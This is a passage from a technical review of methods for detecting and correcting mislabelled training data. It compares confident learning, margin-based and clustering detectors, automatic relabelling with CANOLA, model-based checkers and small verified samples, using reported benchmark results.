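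Chaudhry and colleagues measured the effect of the cut-off on medical images with 5% of their labels changed at random. Confident learning often ranked the examples about as well as their own method, ALED, but its default cut-off was much stricter. On chest X-rays, it found 42% of the wrong labels with a precision of 94%, while ALED found 85% with a precision of 84%. With a different network, confident learning found 17% and ALED found 80%. These are averages over only three runs, and the 42% has a standard error of 14 points, but the gap is large with both networks.

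The stricter cut-off also improved the classifier less. In a separate test on the X-rays with 10% noise, removing the examples that confident learning flagged cut test errors by 6.2%, compared with the 33.8% reported earlier for ALED. ALED's advantage shrank when the networks had no pretraining. On a set of only 546 breast scans, both methods missed more than 90% of the wrong labels.

In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) tested whether a detector could estimate the noise rate itself. They used two collections of aerial and satellite images, UCMerced and EuroSAT, and added between 10% and 70% artificial noise in three patterns, which gave 24 settings. They compared confident learning, the average margin over training (AuM) and TopoFilter, which keeps connected groups of similar images with the same label.

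Each estimate's error is its difference from the true noise rate, as a percentage of the average of the two. On UCMerced, the three methods were off by 6% to 12% on average. On EuroSAT, TopoFilter was off by 16%, confident learning by 24% and AuM by 51%. For a true noise rate of 10%, an estimate of about 17% would have an error of 51%. At noise rates up to 50%, at least one method always came within ten percentage points of the truth, but identifying that method requires knowing the true rate.

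A method can also estimate the number of wrong labels accurately but identify them poorly. Confident learning had the lowest recall in 23 of the 24 settings, yet it most often gave the closest estimate of the noise rate. The estimate is exact whenever precision and recall are equal, even if both are only 60%, because the number of wrong labels the detector misses then equals the number of correct labels it flags.

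### Correct labels that look wrong

Chibane and colleagues tested whether detectors single out rare examples. They used 19 datasets of text and tables, whose labels came from rules such as "a film review containing 'pleasant' is positive". Between 3% and 50% of the labels in each dataset were wrong. They ranked the examples with four detectors, removed the most suspicious ones and counted how many came from rare classes. This removed examples from rare classes faster than the rest.

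In an artificial example, 90 points belong to one class and 10 to the other, and five points of each class have the wrong label. The detector should therefore flag points from both classes, but the ten it ranked most suspicious all came from the rare class. In a collection of text messages, the five examples it ranked most suspicious were all labelled "spam", the rare class, and three of those labels were correct.

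This happens because classifiers tend to be too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. Chibane and colleagues corrected this with calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. After calibration, about 80% of the messages given a spam probability of 0.8 should be spam. Detectors then removed examples from rare and common classes at about the same rate, and classifiers trained on the remaining examples had significantly lower test losses.

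Calibration also needs labelled examples. When those examples had the same kind of errors as the training set, calibration made the results worse about as often as it improved them. Someone with only noisy labels can therefore expect little benefit from it on average.

Images can also be hard to classify without being rare. One aerial photograph in the RESISC45 collection shows a meadow that resembles a forest. Every label-correction method that Nguyen and colleagues tested at first flagged its correct label, "meadow", as suspicious, and all but one changed it to "forest".

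### Wrong labels that look correct

The opposite problem arises when many similar examples share the same error. Asymmetric noise is a simple case. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, the loss at the last epoch missed 12.6% of wrong labels when the noise was symmetric and 49.3% when it was asymmetric. The margin method's miss rate rose less, from 9.5% to 17.7%.

These detectors could rely on the correct label being the most common one in each class. But in the checked part of Clothing1M, one class has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Pickler and colleagues observed that most detectors did no better on that class than flagging labels at random. This failure does not show in the average over all classes.

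Kröber and colleagues found a similar limit with artificial noise. At 70% noise, the correct label usually remained more common than any single wrong one if the errors were spread over many classes. When the errors were concentrated in a few confusions between classes, the detectors could no longer reliably reduce the noise rate, and classifiers trained on the images they kept were mostly less accurate than those trained on all the images.

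*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) provides a text dataset of 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the Polish online marketplace Allegro. About 15% of the products were in the wrong category. Customer complaints and staff checks revealed these errors, and experts determined the correct categories. The other titles belong to popular products, whose categories staff had already reviewed.

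The researchers compared standard training with nine methods intended to resist label noise. They also created four kinds of artificial noise at the same rate for comparison. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels for standard training and two of the methods, early-learning regularisation (ELR) and a simplified form of self-paced learning that drops a fixed share of high-loss examples from each batch.

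| Noise | Standard training | ELR | Dropping high-loss examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 74.8% | – |
| Symmetric | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Asymmetric | 71.9% | 73.2% | 68.3% |
| Based on a classifier's usual confusions | 70.8% | 72.0% | 65.6% |
| Real errors | 63.7% | 63.7% | 59.1% |

Real errors lowered the accuracy of standard training by 11 points, compared with three or four for the artificial ones. On the real errors, none of the nine methods gained more than 0.02 points over standard training, and three did significantly worse, even though the methods had some help from clean labels. Rączkowska and colleagues had chosen each method's settings by its accuracy on correctly labelled validation titles.

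They also checked how often the trained networks predicted the same wrong category as the label on mislabelled titles held out of training. This almost never happened with symmetric and simple asymmetric noise, but with the real errors the rate rose to as much as 70% by the end of training. A detector that compares labels with held-out predictions would accept every wrong label that matched the network's prediction.

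Sellers make the mistakes consistently, so the networks could learn them, and wrong labels can look correct. Safety shoes often appear under "derby shoes" or "ankle boots", and all-season car tyres under "summer tyres". Some specialised categories therefore have few correct examples, and the labels on those examples can look wrong. Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that dropping suspicious examples did so badly because it removed information about small categories that the network could not get elsewhere.

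### Better detection can produce a worse classifier

Removing suspicious labels often improves accuracy. In the tests by Kröber and colleagues, 10% noise lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and cleaning recovered 2.6 of them. The average gain from cleaning was 11.2 points at 30% noise and 15.5 at 50%, but only 4.1 at 70%. At 70% noise, TopoFilter and AuM sometimes flagged more than 90% of the images, leaving too few to train on.

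In 2024, Albert, Valmadre and colleagues, in *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise*, described a detector that found more label errors but led to lower accuracy. They used the web version of Mini-ImageNet by Jiang and colleagues and started with a small-loss detector from a training method called PLS. They trained a second network on the images without using their labels, and fitted a linear classifier to its features to separate the examples that PLS had flagged from the others. The linear classifier detected errors better than PLS had because it could ignore many of PLS's individual mistakes.

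To compare the two detectors, Albert and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained a new network on the rest. These are the results with 20% web noise:

| | No removal | Small loss | Linear separation | All errors known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | – | 0.664 | 0.849 | 1 |
| Wrong labels flagged | – | 50.9% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Correct labels flagged | – | 18.1% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Test accuracy | 56.9% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 60.2% |

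Linear separation detected wrong labels better than the small-loss detector by every measure. Its precision works out to about 65% from the figures, compared with 41% for the small-loss detector. But test accuracy was 0.9 points lower with linear separation, and 3.8 points lower when 80% of the labels were noisy.

The difference comes from which correct images each detector removed. Albert and colleagues found that linear separation tended to remove clear pictures of a single object on a plain white or black background. A network that learns without labels groups such pictures by their background, whatever object they show, so it mixes correct images with irrelevant ones. These simple pictures seem especially useful for learning a class, and the small-loss detector keeps most of them because they are easy to fit.

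Since the two detectors make different mistakes, Albert and colleagues alternated between them every epoch. With 20% noise and the full PLS training method, accuracy was 62.3% with the small-loss detector, 63.0% with linear separation and 64.2% with alternation. Training with perfect knowledge of which labels were wrong gave 64.1%, so alternation left practically no room for better detection to improve accuracy. On the fine-grained Web-bird dataset, a version with some other improvements raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

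AUC, precision and recall count every correct label equally, so they do not show whether a detector removes the correctly labelled examples that are most useful for training. Comparing classifiers trained with and without the removed examples would show this, but only if the test labels are clean.

### Correcting labels automatically

Instead of removing suspicious examples, a program can try to replace their labels. CANOLA, the 2026 method by Nguyen and colleagues, first trains two networks. One sees the whole dataset, and the other sees only examples whose labels match the networks' predictions. CANOLA uses the second network to estimate the transition matrix T, then trains it further on all the data with a loss that takes T into account. Once the loss has stabilised, it blends the predictions into the labels:

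new label = α × prediction + (1 − α) × old label

Suppose α is 0.3 and, for a picture labelled "cat", the model predicts probabilities of 0.10 for cat, 0.85 for dog and 0.05 for chicken. After one round, the label is 73% cat and 26% dog. If the prediction stays the same, "dog" overtakes "cat" in the third round. A mistaken prediction therefore rarely changes a label's top class unless it persists over several rounds.

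Nguyen and colleagues tested CANOLA in 18 settings, using Clothing1M and five other datasets that they labelled with rules, classifiers or language models. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels before and after correction in seven of these settings. DOCTA and SiDyP are alternative methods that rely on the labels of similar examples.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Before | CANOLA | DOCTA | SiDyP |
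|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | Combined rules | 44.1 | 16.4 | 33.6 | 29.8 |
| AGNews | Language model | 19.0 | 16.3 | 22.1 | 29.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers (questions) | Language model | 40.0 | 35.9 | 48.4 | 41.2 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Vision-language model | 30.1 | 21.8 | 26.4 | 20.8 |
| RESISC45 (aerial photographs) | Vision-language model | 35.9 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 29.7 |
| OrganAMNIST (organ scans) | Vision-language model | 76.2 | 66.9 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
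| Clothing1M | Sellers' descriptions | 38.3 | 28.5 | 35.5 | 32.5 |

CANOLA lowered the error rate in all 18 settings, by about a quarter on average, and was best or joint best in 17. Nguyen and colleagues report that under severe noise, classifiers trained on CANOLA's corrected labels outperformed noise-robust training methods by 8% to 67%. These results are strong, especially on Clothing1M, where real sellers made the labelling errors.

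Most of the errors in Clothing1M remained, however. On the two text datasets labelled by a language model, both competing methods raised the error rate. A dataset owner without clean labels could not tell whether a correction method had helped, because the changed labels would look just as plausible as improved ones.

### Language and vision-language models as checkers

A large pretrained model can also check labels without being trained on the dataset. CLIPCleaner, for example, uses a vision-language model to test whether an image matches its label. Pickler and colleagues ranked only detectors that work from the noisy dataset itself, so they left out detectors like this one, which depend on outside training data.

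An outside model has not fitted this dataset's mistakes, but its own accuracy limits its usefulness. The 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that Nguyen and colleagues used gave the wrong class for 35.9% of the RESISC45 photographs, while a small classifier had mislabelled 14.7% of the same collection. If the vision-language model checked the classifier's labels and flagged every disagreement, it would wrongly flag at least 35.9 − 14.7 = 21.2% of the photographs. Even if it also caught every wrong label, its precision would be at most 14.7 / (14.7 + 21.2), or 41%.

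Larger models should do better, but in the ImageNet recheck described earlier, annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer in only about half of the disputed cases. A disagreement is therefore a good reason for a person to check the label, but replacing it automatically would often be a mistake. A model is also poor at checking labels it produced itself.

### What a small verified sample provides

Checking a random sample by hand solves part of the problem at low cost. To estimate a noise rate ε with a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the number of labels to check is

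n = 1.96² × ε(1 − ε) / d²

Estimating a noise rate of about 20% with a margin of three percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or 683 labels. This number hardly depends on the size of the dataset. If the noise rate is unknown, planning for the worst case, ε = 50%, takes 1,068 labels. At 20% noise, narrowing the margin from three points to one takes nine times as many labels, about 6,150.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the checkers are right. It also gives only the overall rate. Estimating the rate for each class with the same precision would take about 683 checks per class, or 683,000 for a dataset with 1,000 classes.

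In a collection of a million images with 20% noise, the 683 checks would find about 137 of the 200,000 wrong labels, or 0.07%. The owner could use them to estimate how many labels to flag, but would still need a detector to find the wrong ones. If its precision were 65%, as on Food-101N, a person checking the flagged labels would find one wrong label for every 1.5 checks, compared with one in five when checking at random.

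The owner can also test the detector on the sample. If the detector flags 96 of the 137 wrong labels, its estimated recall is 70%, with a margin of error of about eight points. This test would reveal a detector that misses most errors, but not one that fails only in a rare class. To measure precision, the owner can check a separate random sample of the flagged labels.

Tuning a detector on verified labels seems to help less. Pickler and colleagues saved the predictions from every epoch, then chose which epochs to average using 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples, with the wrong labels among them identified. On Clothing1M, the margin method missed 28.5% of the wrong labels without tuning and 28.4% when tuned on 10% of the examples. On the worst CIFAR-10 labels, the share it missed fell from 12.6% to 11.5%. The clustering method gained more from tuning but never outperformed the margin method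 on images.

Tuning on a very small set can make the search worse. On a table of mushroom descriptions, tuning on 1% of the training data, about 59 examples, raised the margin method's misses from 0.2% to 12.4%. When it was tuned on about 295 examples, misses were 0.5%.

Other uses of clean data need fewer labels. Chibane and colleagues found that calibration began to help with a few dozen clean examples and that the benefit levelled off after about 100. Albert and colleagues report that 100 images checked by people are enough to approximate their linear separator well.

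A user would need more clean data than either figure, because Chibane and colleagues also used a clean validation set to choose the training settings and the share of examples to remove, from 10% to 90%, keeping the best of 1,440 combinations. The hundred calibration examples improved the ranking of suspicious labels, but choosing how many to remove still depended on the larger clean set.
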